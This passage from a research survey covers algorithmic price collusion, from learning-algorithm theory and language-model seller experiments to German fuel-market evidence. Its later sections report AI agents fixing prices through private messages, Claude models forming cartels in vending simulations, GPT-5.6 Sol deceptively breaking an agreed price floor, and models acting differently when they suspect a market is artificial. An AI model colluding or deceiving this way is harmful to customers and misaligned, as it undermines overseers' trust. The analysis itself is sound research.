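| 3rd | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 4th | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 5th | 0.80 | 0.95 |

In the middle column, both sellers first calculate the correct best response, 0.70. But they make this move at the same time, and it is much larger than their earlier experiments. Once it enters their records, r jumps from 0 to about 0.5, and both calculate 0.80 again. They then have no reason to change their prices, so they never collect the data that would correct the error.

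In the right-hand column, the sellers start below the competitive price and end up near the monopoly price. Both raise their prices at once, which makes customers look less sensitive to price than they are, so both raise them further. By the time each charges 0.95, r is 0.92. The true best response to 0.95 is 0.74, but neither seller has data that would show this.

The general theorem covers any number of identical sellers with linear demand and long price histories. Prices end above the competitive level if every seller's average experimental price starts above its best response to the others' average, or if every seller's starts below it. In both cases, all the sellers first move in the same direction. With two sellers, at least a quarter of the possible pairs of these starting averages meet the theorem's condition.

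More experimentation weakens the effect, because shared price changes then make up a smaller part of all price changes. When the experimentation has a standard deviation of 0.05, the sellers who start around 0.80 settle at about 0.77. Chance also affects the outcome when prices start near the competitive price. In 2,500 simulations by Baek and colleagues, with noisy sales and an average starting price of 0.66, about a quarter stayed near the competitive price and the rest moved close to the monopoly price.

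They also simulated 801 representative rental units in Boston, each with its own owner, under a more realistic model of demand. After 50 experimental rents and 450 calculated ones, the median rent was above the competitive level for most of the starting points they tried. With only 10 experimental rents, averaging 20% below the competitive level, nearly all units had rents well above it after five calculated rents. These results support the mechanism outside the small market, but they are not evidence about actual rents in Boston, because the simulation uses those rents as its competitive level.

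### Sellers who keep experimenting

The prices in the table stay high only because the sellers stop experimenting. If each kept varying its price independently, its records would fill up with price changes that its rival did not share, r would shrink toward zero, and the calculated price would fall toward 0.667.

Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, study this case with random noise in sales. They call sellers oblivious if they ignore rivals' prices and informed if they include those prices in their demand estimates. When oblivious sellers gradually reduce their price experiments, average prices settle at a level that depends on chance. In simulations where two sellers reduced their experiments on the same schedule, prices ended above the competitive level in most runs. When one seller experimented much more than the other, final prices clustered around the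 competitive level. When all oblivious sellers keep experimenting at a constant rate, prices converge to the competitive level, but the continuing random price changes cost each seller some profit.

The proof of that last result requires experiments to be strong relative to the influence of rivals' prices. Wu and Zeevi tested the result in 18 simulated settings. Prices converged in all of them, even though each fell far short of this requirement, so the result probably holds under weaker conditions than the proof assumes.

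Informed sellers reach the competitive price even if their experiments fade, so they avoid the lasting cost. Wu and Zeevi conclude that each seller does better by including rivals' prices, whatever the others do. They attribute high prices among oblivious sellers to "failures to learn", not collusion.

Part of this argument is that oblivious sellers would not let their experiments fade. A seller who experiments much more than its rivals learns the correct response to them, while the rivals generally keep responding incorrectly, so each seller wants to experiment at least as much as the others. This reasoning is less convincing when prices are already high. Two oblivious sellers who both earn more than the competitive profit could each respond better to the other, but they have no obvious reason to suspect this. Better responses would also lower the price.

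### Trials that coincide and estimates that move together

Programs that estimate no demand curve can make a similar mistake. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) gives an example in which sellers can charge only 0.50 or 2. Costs are zero, total sales are 3 minus the lowest price, and sellers who charge the same price share the customers equally. Each seller's profit is as follows.

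| | Rival charges 2 | Rival charges 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller charges 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Seller charges 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.625 |

Charging 0.50 earns a seller more whatever its rival does, so a seller that understood the table would always charge it. Both would earn more if both charged 2, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

Karsten Hansen, Kanishka Misra and Mallesh Pai (2021) analyzed sellers that use a method called upper confidence bound. For each price, the program adds a bonus to the average profit so far, and the bonus is larger the less often it has tried that price. It then charges the price with the highest total. Baek and colleagues explain what happens when two copies compete and sales contain no noise. After two rounds, both programs have tried each price once and hold identical records. If they tried the prices in the same order, both recorded 1 for the high price and 0.625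 for the low one. If they tried them in opposite orders, both recorded 0 for the high price and 1.25 for the low one. Because the method involves no randomness, they make the same choice in every later round, and neither again earns the 1.25 it could get by undercutting the other. The high price then always earns 1 and the low price always earns 0.625, so in the long run both programs favor the high price.

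A later paper by Douglas and co-authors (2024) extends this to every learning method of this type without randomness, provided both sellers use the same one. The proof also assumes that sales don't vary randomly, because random differences in sales would give the programs different records, and they would eventually try different prices in the same round.

Banchio and Mantegazza show that high prices can persist even when the programs experiment randomly and independently. Their main example is a simple form of Q-learning that has no memory of the previous round, so it cannot punish a competitor. It keeps one estimate for each price and updates only the estimate for the price it just charged.

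Suppose both programs charge 2 and estimate its value at about 1. Occasionally one tries 0.50 and earns 1.25, so its estimate for the low price rises until it exceeds its estimate for the high price and the program switches. The other program then earns nothing at 2 and soon switches too. Both now earn 0.625, so their estimates for the low price fall. They rarely charge 2, so their estimates for it stay close to what it earned when both charged it. Eventually the estimates for the low price fall below those for the high price, and both programs return to 2. The errors in the two programs' estimates rise and fall together even though the programs experiment independently, which Banchio and Mantegazza call spontaneous coupling.

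They work out how much experimentation is needed to break the cycle in another prisoner's dilemma. Two players each have $2 and can keep it or put it into a common pot. The pot grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and the players share it equally. Keeping the money is always better for the individual player. If ε is the share of rounds in which a program chooses at random, the cycle can persist only when

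ε < 1 − √((2 − g) / g)

For g = 1.8 the limit is 0.67, so a program would have to choose at random in two-thirds of rounds to guarantee that it escapes the cycle. For g = 1.2 the limit is 0.18, which is still above the 0.1 or less that researchers typically use. Below the limit, the programs' starting estimates determine whether they end up in the cycle or keep their money.

The proof treats learning as a smooth process of many tiny updates and assumes that both programs start with the same estimates. Banchio and Mantegazza found similar cycles in simulations without the second assumption. Their formula for the time spent in each phase also requires equal exploration rates, and *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) relies on simulations when the rates differ.

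The trouble comes from updating some estimates much faster than others. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that a program that learns about all its prices at the same speed will learn to make the individually best choice whenever one choice is best regardless of what the others do. Synchronous programs learn at the same speed about every price, which explains why those of Asker and colleagues priced competitively when they ignored future profits. The result extends to a market with 100 permitted prices up to 10 and a unit cost of 2, where such programs can settle only at 2.03 or 2.13.

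None of these programs can remember a rival's last move, but *Self-play Q-learners can provably collude in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and co-authors, 2025) proves a result for programs that can. Under certain conditions, a Q-learning program that plays against itself moves from constant undercutting to win-stay, lose-shift, the rule with a one-round punishment that Kasberger and colleagues observed in simulations. The theorem supports the other side of the earlier dispute because it proves that simple programs can learn a working punishment. It covers only two actions and assumes payoffs without noise, which Wu and Zeevi point out is true of most theory in this field.

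### A sound learning rule against a fixed mix of prices

The mechanisms described so far that involve learning all depend on some defect in what the programs learn. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that high prices can also arise when one seller's learning rule has a strong guarantee and the other seller responds to it profitably.

Regret is how much more a seller would have earned by charging, in every round, the single price that turned out to be best overall. A no-regret algorithm guarantees that average regret per round shrinks toward zero, whatever the rival does. Many standard learning methods have this property.

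In the basic market, two sellers sell the same product, which costs them nothing to produce, and in each round the cheaper seller gets the one unit of demand. Permitted prices run in small equal steps up to 1. The monopoly price is 1, and the competitive price is at most two steps above zero. One seller, the learner, uses a no-regret algorithm. The other, the optimizer, can draw its price at random from the same fixed distribution in every round, without reacting to the learner.

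Suppose the optimizer picks its price uniformly at random between 0 and 1. If the learner charges p, it sells whenever the optimizer's price is higher, which happens with probability 1 − p, so it earns p × (1 − p) on average. The best price is 0.50, which earns 0.25. A no-regret algorithm will learn to charge it nearly all the time. The optimizer then sells only when its price is below 0.50, which happens in half of the rounds. Its average price in those rounds is 0.25, so it earns 0.125 per round on average. Buyers pay 0.375 on average, in a market where competition would bring the price down almost to zero.

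The optimizer can do better with a different mix. In the mix that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues computed for 100 permitted prices, the learner earns about the same, roughly 0.37, at every price from 0.36 to 0.98. For example, a price of 0.50 wins about 74% of rounds, while 0.98 wins about 37% but earns about twice as much per sale. By adjusting the mix slightly, the optimizer can make 0.98 the most profitable of these prices for the learner, and the learner settles there. Each seller then earns about 0.37, and buyers pay about 0.74.

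The theorem itself is broader, covering any no-regret algorithm and any optimizer that earns at least as much as it would by pricing uniformly at random. But it guarantees the optimizer only about 1% of the monopoly profit, and the learner even less. These lower bounds matter in theory because they stay the same as the price steps shrink, while the competitive price goes to zero. The 0.74 figure comes from calculations with up to 200 prices, and Arunachaleswaran and colleagues have not proved it for every number of prices. They also assume that the learner observes the rival's entire mix. Their results extend to logit demand if customers are sensitive enough to price differences, but total sales remain fixed there too.

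If the learner uses a stricter kind of algorithm, described below, the pair is also a Nash equilibrium in the choice of algorithms. Neither seller could earn more by switching to any other algorithm, including one that threatens its rival, apart from gains that become negligible over a long game. As with Friedman's strategy, sellers won't necessarily reach this equilibrium.

### When both sellers' learning leads to competition

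Low regret for both sellers doesn't guarantee competitive prices either, as Nadav and Piliouras showed in 2010. For example, suppose both sellers always charge the same price, drawn each round from the optimizer's best mix. The price averages 0.74 and each seller's profit averages 0.37. Neither seller could have earned more by charging any single price throughout, so neither has any regret. But whenever both charged 0.80, either could have nearly doubled its profit for that round by charging 0.79.

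Swap regret detects this. It measures how much more a seller would have earned by replacing each price it used with the best substitute for that price, for example 0.79 every time it charged 0.80. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues credit two earlier papers, by Chassang and Ortner (2023) and by Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), with proving that if both sellers' average swap regret shrinks to zero, the average price converges to the competitive one. Both sellers must meet this condition, because an optimizer using a fixed mix of prices can keep prices high against a learner with no swap regret. The two earlier papers also suggest that authorities could look for swap regret as a sign of collusion, which a later section discusses.

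Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that another group of algorithms also competes prices down when both sellers use them. These are no-regret algorithms that almost always choose a price close to the best one against the rival's average past behavior, as many standard methods do. The proof eliminates the highest price first, then the next highest, and so on, because a seller gains by undercutting the highest price still in use. It guarantees that prices eventually fall, but its bound on the number of rounds contains the factor k^(3k), where k is the number of permitted prices. With 20 prices, that factor has 79 digits. Actual convergence may be far faster, but the theorem does not rule out a long period of high prices.

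### Whether to call it collusion

Under the narrow definition of collusion that Calvano and colleagues share with Harrington, high prices without a reward-punishment scheme are a failure to optimize. This fits the sellers who misread demand and the programs with synchronized trials or coupled estimates, since each could earn more, at least for a time, with better information. A practical argument for the narrow definition is that the fast seller in the first example only responds profitably to a competitor's price. If that were collusion, it would be hard to explain what the seller should have done instead.

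Banchio and Mantegazza nevertheless call coupling a form of collusion. They argue that, to an outside observer, its results look the same as those of a market where sellers observe each other imperfectly and punish suspected price cuts. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues object to the narrow definition. In their equilibrium, buyers pay 0.74 even though both sellers are optimizing and neither algorithm contains an explicit threat, so the high price fits neither of the usual categories. They suggest that the definition may have to include such cases. A law that prohibited only threats would permit both algorithms.

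But the optimizer in that equilibrium is deterred from undercutting the learner all the time. While the learner charges 0.98, the optimizer could charge 0.97 in every round and earn 0.97 instead of 0.37. The gain would not last, because the learner would soon find that lower prices earned more and start undercutting. The optimizer therefore holds back for the same reason as a seller in a tacitly collusive market, although the learner does not. The learner's reaction was not designed as a punishment, and any no-regret algorithm would eventually respond in a similar way. Whether it counts as a threat depends on whether threats are defined by their effect on the rival or by what the rule was designed to do.

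## Experiments with language models as sellers

Unlike the programs discussed so far, which cannot explain their prices, a language model writes out a plan before it sets a price. Researchers can therefore look for threats and concerns about retaliation in its text as well as in its behavior. It also needs no training in the market where it sells, so the objection that software would take years to learn to charge high prices does not apply. In some experiments the sellers can react only to each other's prices, so any collusion has to be tacit. In others they can exchange messages, and several models have used these messages to fix prices explicitly.

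### Two prompts for the same seller

Fish and co-authors put GPT-4 in charge of both sellers in the standard test market. They ran their main experiment in December 2023 and January 2024, and several generations of models have since replaced GPT-4. They chose it after asking five models to set prices for a seller with no rival. Only GPT-4 found the most profitable price in all three of its runs. Llama 2 never produced a valid answer, and Claude 2.1 refused to continue in two runs, once because its advice might help to manipulate prices. When the researchers erased GPT-4's notes to itself after every round, it found the most profitable price for a single seller in 6 of 12 runs instead of all 12.

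Each two-seller market ran for 300 rounds. The sellers had little information besides the market history and their own notes. They did not know the demand formula or whether the rival was a computer, and nothing in the instructions suggested cooperation or retaliation.

The two versions of the instructions differed only in their last few lines. The first, here called the profit prompt, told the seller to explore different strategies but "not take actions which undermine profitability". The second, the sales prompt, allowed risky or aggressive experiments and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

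Both prompts led to supracompetitive prices in 21 markets each. With the sales prompt, the average price over the last 50 rounds was 1.69, which is a price index of 0.48, and the profit index was 0.55. With the profit prompt, prices were substantially higher and sometimes exceeded the monopoly price, and total profit came close to the monopoly level. The extra sentence in the sales prompt apparently changed how much weight GPT-4 gave to information it already had. When Fish and co-authors asked whether a lower price than the competitor's typically sells more, GPT-4 answered yes 20 times out of 20 under either prompt.

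Prices stayed high when demand varied randomly and when one seller had a better product. When the sellers had different prompts, the one with the profit prompt charged more, and its rival earned more. The seller with the profit prompt charged less against a rival with a different prompt than against a copy of itself, so its price depended on both sellers' instructions.

Another variation told the sellers that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. Impatient sellers should find undercutting more attractive, but the average price was 1.685, almost the same as before. This is not very surprising, because any seller with a discount factor below 1 prefers earlier profit, and the instruction did not require a discount factor below 0.39, the threshold for Friedman's strategy.

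In February 2026, the researchers repeated the profit-prompt experiment with GPT-5.2, released by OpenAI two months earlier, at a high reasoning setting. The average price was 1.79, a price index of 0.70, but the average profit index was only 0.43. Two sellers who both charged 1.79 would have had a profit index of about 0.89, so in some of the 21 markets the prices must have been very unequal or far above the monopoly level. The newer model still charged more than the competitive price but was no better at turning high prices into profit.

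Prompt wording had a similar effect in auctions. Two GPT-4 bidders competed repeatedly for an item that was worth the same amount to both. The higher bidder won and paid its own bid, so competition in a single round should push both bids up to the item's full value. One prompt pointed out that lower bids mean lower payments, and the other that higher bids win more often. The bidders together kept 23% of the item's value as profit under the first prompt and about 1% under the second.

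### Fear of a price war

If the sellers avoid undercutting because they expect retaliation, their written plans might mention it. Fish and co-authors split GPT-4's plans into 88,419 sentences and found 239 that mention a price war. They used a standard method for comparing the meaning of texts and classified 221 of these as closer to avoiding a price war than to starting one. About 60% of the 221 came from sellers with the profit prompt, who also charged more.

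A model's stated reasons may have nothing to do with its choice, so the researchers tested whether what a model writes affects its prices. They rewound each market to an early round, replaced one seller's plan with a warning about price wars, erased its other notes and let it choose a price again. Over 3,024 restarts, the new price was on average 0.039 higher than the seller's original choice. When they inserted advice to undercut instead, the price was 0.038 lower. Each change is a little under 9% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. The researchers erased the old notes in both tests, so the erasure cannot explain both the rise and the fall.

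The test is good evidence that the content of a note affects the next price, but weaker evidence that fear of price wars explains the high prices in the original runs, where fewer than 0.3% of the sentences mention price wars. The inserted warning raised prices by only 0.020 under the profit prompt, compared with 0.058 under the sales prompt. Fish and co-authors take this as a sign that sellers with the profit prompt were already avoiding price wars without writing about them, but those sellers may have had less room to raise a price that was already high. The experiment with impatient sellers also fits the price-war explanation poorly, because their plans were 1.8 times as likely to express concern about price wars as those written under the sales prompt, yet both groups charged the same prices.

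The prices themselves offer little evidence of punishment. Under the profit prompt, a 10-cent cut by one seller was associated with a cut of about 1 cent by the other in the next round, compared with about a fifth of a cent under the sales prompt. Fish and co-authors consider this consistent with a reward-punishment scheme that is steeper under the profit prompt. However, a seller that cared only about immediate profit would also cut its price in response. In this market, its best response to a 10-cent cut from a high price is a cut of about 4 cents. The measured responses are smaller than that, so they are hardly retaliation unless the sellers react much more strongly to large cuts than to the small changes that make up most of the data. Forcing a large price cut, as Calvano and colleagues did with Q-learning, would test this more directly.

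Asking a model whether it will collude is not a reliable test either. In October 2024, the researchers asked ChatGPT whether its help with prices would lead them to collude with other sellers, and the reply assured them that it would not. A merchant could ask in good faith, get the same answer, and still end up with a model that behaves like the sellers in the experiment.

### Dividing the market

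Sellers can also avoid competition by staying out of each other's markets. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024) tests this with two firms that can each produce two goods. The firms choose quantities, and the price of each good is 100 minus half of its total output. Firm 1 can make good A for 40 a unit and good B for 50, while firm 2 has the opposite costs. The market runs for 50 rounds, and in each round a firm's model receives the record of the most recent 15 rounds and its own notes. It cannot send messages, and it is not told how much its competitor earns or when the market will end.

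If both firms compete in both goods, each makes about 47 units of the good that costs it less to make and 27 of the other. Both goods sell for 63.3, and each firm earns 1,444 a round. If each firm makes only the good that costs it less, it does best by producing 60 units. The price rises to 70, and each firm earns 1,800 a round. Consumer surplus, the difference between what the goods are worth to buyers and what they pay, falls by a third.

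Lin and colleagues tested six language models from 2024 and 2025, each against a copy of itself. Many of the models divided the market, but only a few also restricted output enough to hurt buyers. In the run the researchers describe most closely, two copies of GPT-4.1 divided the goods completely, and consumer surplus fell to 73% of its competitive level. The difference between dividing the market and restricting output is important because some specialization is efficient when each firm is better at making one good. Efficiency cannot fully explain the division, however, because two copies of GPT-4.1 also divided the market when the two costs were nearly equal, at 49 and 50.

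The firms never went back to a good that they had stopped making, although doing so would have raised their profit at first. If firm 2 makes 60 units of good B, firm 1 can add 20 units and earn another 200 in that round. If firm 2 then entered the market for good A and both firms returned to competition, firm 1 would lose 356 in every later round. Lin and colleagues infer that the models understood this risk. They may have, but a model that has not made a good for 15 rounds has no recent sales of it in its history and may just be repeating what has worked. The same ambiguity arose with Q-learning programs that had stopped trying other prices. Forcing a firm to re-enter would at least show whether the other retaliates.

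### A prohibition in the prompt and enforcement from outside

*Institutional AI* (2026), by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, uses the same kind of market to compare three ways of governing the sellers. In the first, the sellers face no restrictions. In the second, their prompts contain a prohibition. In the third, a system outside the models enforces public rules while the market runs and keeps a log that nobody can alter.

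Lee reports that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran 90 markets under each arrangement, using every possible pairing of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Outside enforcement reduced collusion, but the written prohibition did not. Pairs of different models colluded about as much as two copies of the same model.

A prohibition had no effect, although a harmless sentence about sales volume lowered prices in GPT-4's markets. One possible reason is that the sentence about sales points to a different way of making money, whereas the effect of a prohibition depends on what the model treats as a violation. A firm that never contacts its competitor can easily regard staying out of an unprofitable market as an independent business decision. Enforcement based on outcomes does not depend on the firm's interpretation, but it is much easier in a simulation, where an overseer can see every quantity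 and no seller can hide its conduct.

### Four models in one market

Sellers in real markets are likely to buy software from different companies, so Lee tested four models in the four-seller test market, where the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The models were Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and a Flash model from DeepSeek. Lee used each provider's cheapest model at its lowest available reasoning level, so the results are a poor guide to how the companies' strongest models would behave.

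The prompt was a shortened version of the profit prompt. The sellers saw the last 20 rounds and could write themselves a plan and an insight of up to 40 words each. Lee ran 20 markets of 200 rounds for each of 11 combinations of sellers. The table covers the last 50 rounds. A market counts as settled if prices changed noticeably in at most five of those rounds.

| Sellers | Profit index | Average price | Settled markets (of 20) |
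|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 |
| Two DeepSeek, two GPT | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 |
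| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

In markets where every seller ran the same model, Claude captured 79% of the gain from monopoly, Gemini 72% and DeepSeek 24%. The GPT sellers captured none of it, even though they were not competing. In 14 of their 20 markets, prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, so far above the monopoly price that many customers bought nothing and buyers were worse off than under a monopoly. In two others, prices fell below cost. The GPT sellers' plans contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay close to the other sellers' prices. Prices therefore followed whichever seller had changed its price last, much as the two booksellers' programs followed each other without regard to demand.

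Some of the other averages combine very different outcomes. In four of the 20 Gemini markets, prices stopped changing at 3.00, where each seller earned less than half the competitive profit. The sellers' notes described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium. About half of the DeepSeek markets ended near the competitive price after a series of one-cent undercuts, and the rest settled between 1.6 and 2.2.

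Lee concludes that the tendency to collude is a property of the model. The four models did behave differently under the same instructions, but Lee tested only one prompt, and GPT-4's prices depended heavily on the prompt. GPT-5 nano's drift is also not typical of every GPT model, since GPT-5.2, with the same kind of prompt and much more reasoning, earned an average profit well above the competitive level in its two-seller market.

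### Who raises the price and who profits

The final prices depended heavily on the sellers' opening prices. Gemini opened at 3.00 in all 220 cases and Claude at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds and mostly stopped falling. Gemini's prices started and ended higher than Claude's, so its effect was more to keep the market price high than to raise it.

Both opening prices are round numbers that the models may have chosen because they are midpoints. Lee's prompt allowed prices from 0 to 5, and the middle of that range is 2.50. The midpoint between the unit cost of 1 and the maximum of 5 is 3.00. If the models did choose midpoints, a different maximum could have changed the opening prices and perhaps the final ones. Lee did not test this, but the possibility is a reason not to treat the exact price levels as characteristics of the models.

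Mixing models did not consistently reduce profits. The markets combining Gemini with either Claude or DeepSeek earned more than the average of the corresponding single-model markets, while Claude and DeepSeek together earned less. With one seller of each kind, the profit index was only 0.02, compared with an average of 0.40 in the single-model markets. None of the seven mixed markets differed significantly from its single-model benchmark on Lee's main test after correction for multiple comparisons, so the overall pattern is more informative than any single difference. The effect on stability was much clearer. Only 11 of 100 markets with at least one GPT seller settled, compared with 102 of 120 without one.

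The seller that held the price up earned less than its partners. The next table gives each model's average price and profit index in the pairings without GPT.

| Market | Higher-priced model | Lower-priced model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | Gemini: 2.09, index 0.88 | Claude: 2.07, index 0.95 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | Gemini: 1.85, index 0.59 | DeepSeek: 1.79, index 0.87 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | Claude: 1.59, index 0.27 | DeepSeek: 1.53, index 0.39 |

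When Gemini was paired with DeepSeek, for example, DeepSeek's price was six cents lower, which gave it about 27% more sales per seller with a margin only 7% smaller. Gemini could have removed this advantage by matching the lower price. But once the market had settled, it lowered its price in the round after a new undercut only 22% of the time, compared with 51% in the first 30 rounds, so the difference in profit persisted.

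Economists call this pattern price leadership. One seller keeps its price high and loses customers to followers who charge slightly less, and the followers benefit from the high price without losing customers this way. An authority looking for the seller responsible for the high price would thus find the one that gained little from it. DeepSeek earned the most in each of its pairings and GPT the least, but in markets with one seller of each kind, Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek. Lee nevertheless describes the ranking as unchanged.

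The settled Claude and Gemini sellers responded to a new undercut in the next round only about one time in five, so a large price cut would probably have been profitable, at least briefly. This looks more like sellers having stopped looking for better prices than like a working threat of punishment. But most undercuts in the data may have been small, and Lee did not force large ones, so the sellers might have responded more strongly to a large cut.

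The models' notes do not settle the question. DeepSeek mentioned price wars in 53% of its notes and Claude in only 4%, even though Claude's markets had much higher prices. Such mentions may reflect a fear that keeps prices high, or a price war already under way. Lee treats the notes as descriptions, not as evidence of what caused the prices.

### Sellers that can exchange messages

Sellers that can communicate can also collude explicitly. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing experiment with three to eight agents that had the same wholesale cost and each tried to maximize its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate which niches each agent would cover. By the third round, the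 agents had agreed on minimum prices.

Anthropic then removed all direct communication and reports that the agents still colluded by matching each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. This second result is hard to assess because competing sellers will also end up with the same price if buyers regard their products as identical. The price level would be better evidence of collusion than the match, but Anthropic reports neither that level nor the number of runs. The messages about minimum prices are much stronger evidence because they can be interpreted without knowing what the competitive price would be.

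Anthropic blames similarity between agents, since copies of one model tend to make the same choice in the same situation. That may explain why the agents agreed so fast. But high prices did not require similarity in the experiments without communication. In Lee's study, Gemini paired with Claude had the highest profit index, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found no advantage for identical pairs.

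Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, gives models a longer and less structured task. In its Vending-Bench 2 test, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. It negotiates with suppliers, sets prices and deals with customers, and its score is the final bank balance. According to the Japanese-language site TechFeed, a run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay each other.

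Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, formed a price-fixing cartel there. Radio Royal adds that the price of bottled water rose to $3 and that the model wrote, "My pricing coordination worked." The model also raised its Kit Kat price by 75% when a rival ran short. This was an independent response to scarcity, although news reports tend to list it alongside the cartel.

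Later models did not follow a steady trend. Andon Labs' post *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* describes a model that behaved better and earned less. It declined to raise prices together with a competitor called George because this was "risky and probably against the rules". The post contrasts this with the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wrote that ethics and integrity mattered more than short-term gains from collusion. Opus 4.8 seemed worried about consequences instead, including penalties that somebody might have programmed into the simulation.

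Collusion returned with the next model tested, Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model was the only one to initiate price collusion in an Arena match against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The model also planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. In other business simulations that Andon Labs ran internally, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs. Good conduct by one model is therefore weak evidence that the developer's next model will behave well.

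### A broken price agreement and an honesty rating

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 competed in the Arena. Human pseudonyms hid each model's identity from the others, but not the fact that it was an AI system. According to TechCrunch, as quoted by Reece (2026), Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15. All three were paying $1.50 a bottle, and Sol promised that everyone would sell out within days at a profit. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its price to $2.14.

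The cut reduced Sol's 65-cent margin by one cent and gave it the lowest price at the location, the same incentive to undercut as in the single-round market. The messages made it easy to agree on a price but gave Sol no reason to keep the agreement. The broken agreement saved buyers one cent, at least initially. The Arena has no known competitive or monopoly price, so there is no way to convert these prices into a price index. The Arena provides evidence that models try to fix prices, but not of how much they succeed in raising them.

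In the Arena round, Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to TechFeed. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 finished first with an average balance of $11,182, but that figure is its average over five runs of the single-seller test, in which it had no rivals to collude with. The higher figure is therefore not evidence that collusion was profitable.

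Days before these reports, Anthropic had announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behavior among its recent models. TechFeed's summary treats the Arena result as a direct challenge to that claim, though price fixing is not the same as deception. In the episode with the $2.15 minimum, Sol deceived its partners, while the other two accepted its proposal. A seller that keeps its word to a cartel is honest with the other members, and the harm falls on customers, who never see the messages. Anthropic's claim could therefore be true even if Opus 5 is willing to fix prices, and a low deception rate might even make a model a more dependable cartel member.

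### Artificial markets and one-sided instructions

Models may behave differently when they suspect a market is not real. In its post on Opus 4.8, Andon Labs notes that a model can excuse bad conduct if it thinks no real people are affected. The same suspicion led Opus 4.8 to expect hidden penalties and refuse to collude, so it can make a model's conduct better or worse. The Arena results therefore may not predict how the models would treat real competitors.

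The objection is weaker for experiments without communication, because charging a high price is not obviously wrong and needs no excuse. Prices were also high both in Lee's experiment, where the instructions mention a game and rounds, and in that of Fish and co-authors, where a more natural-sounding prompt asks for help with a user's product. The models could still have recognized a textbook market from their training data. Partly for this reason, Lin and colleagues chose a less familiar market with two goods, and their sellers still divided it.

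The instructions also reward only profit. Radio Royal points out that the Arena told Opus 4.6 to do whatever it takes, so the model was partly following orders when it formed a cartel. A careful company would give its software additional instructions, so these experiments may exaggerate what such a company should expect. But the pricing experiments use milder prompts that ask for long-run profit, which is what most businesses want from pricing software, and the sellers had no way to conspire.

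The study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, which tested a written prohibition, suggests that additional instructions may not be enough to prevent collusion. But Opus 4.8 refused to join a cartel merely because it guessed that there was a rule against it and that breaking the rule was risky. The two results are compatible if models respond more to the prospect of a penalty than to the prohibition itself. However, the results come from different models and markets, and testing this explanation would require varying the rule and the penalty separately for the same sellers.

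## Prices in markets that use pricing software

In a simulation, researchers know which software each seller uses and what the competitive price is, and they can force a price cut to see what follows. Economists who study real markets usually lack these advantages. They see prices, sometimes sales, and rarely the software. Sellers also choose whether to adopt the software, so those who do may differ from the others in many ways. Because the competitive and monopoly prices are unknown, field studies cannot report a price index or a profit index. Most report changes in prices or in margins (prices minus costs).

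### German gas stations

Since August 2013, German gas stations have had to report price changes in real time to a public authority, which passes them on to apps and websites. The policy was meant to help drivers find cheap fuel, but stations can also use the data to watch their competitors. Assad, Clark and colleagues (*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, 2024) used these records to study the pricing software that became widely available in Germany in 2017. They found that adoption raised margins only at stations with competitors nearby. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted.

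Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) reported smaller average effects in a working paper with the same title than in the final version of the study. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the four authors, summarized the final version shortly before it appeared.

| | 2020 working paper | 2023 summary of the final version |
|---|---|---|
| Signs used to detect adoption | 3 | 4 |
| Stations classified as adopters | 3,323 of 16,027 | about 20% |
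| Increase in an adopter's margin | 9% | about 15% |
| Increase where every station in a small market adopted | 38% (two stations) | almost 40% (two or three stations) |

The Marketing Science Institute's notice of a talk by Ershov (MSI, 2024) gives 30% for the last row. The difference from the table's figure is small compared with the statistical uncertainty, at least in the working paper, whose data are consistent with an increase of anywhere from 10% to 66%.

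#### Finding the adopters

No public record shows which stations use pricing software, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. They compared a station's behavior before and after every possible week and took the week with the sharpest difference as a candidate break. In the final version of the paper, they did this for four measures: the number of price changes a day, the speed of response to competitors, the response to crude oil prices, and the response to local weather. They classified a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures had breaks within four weeks of each other.

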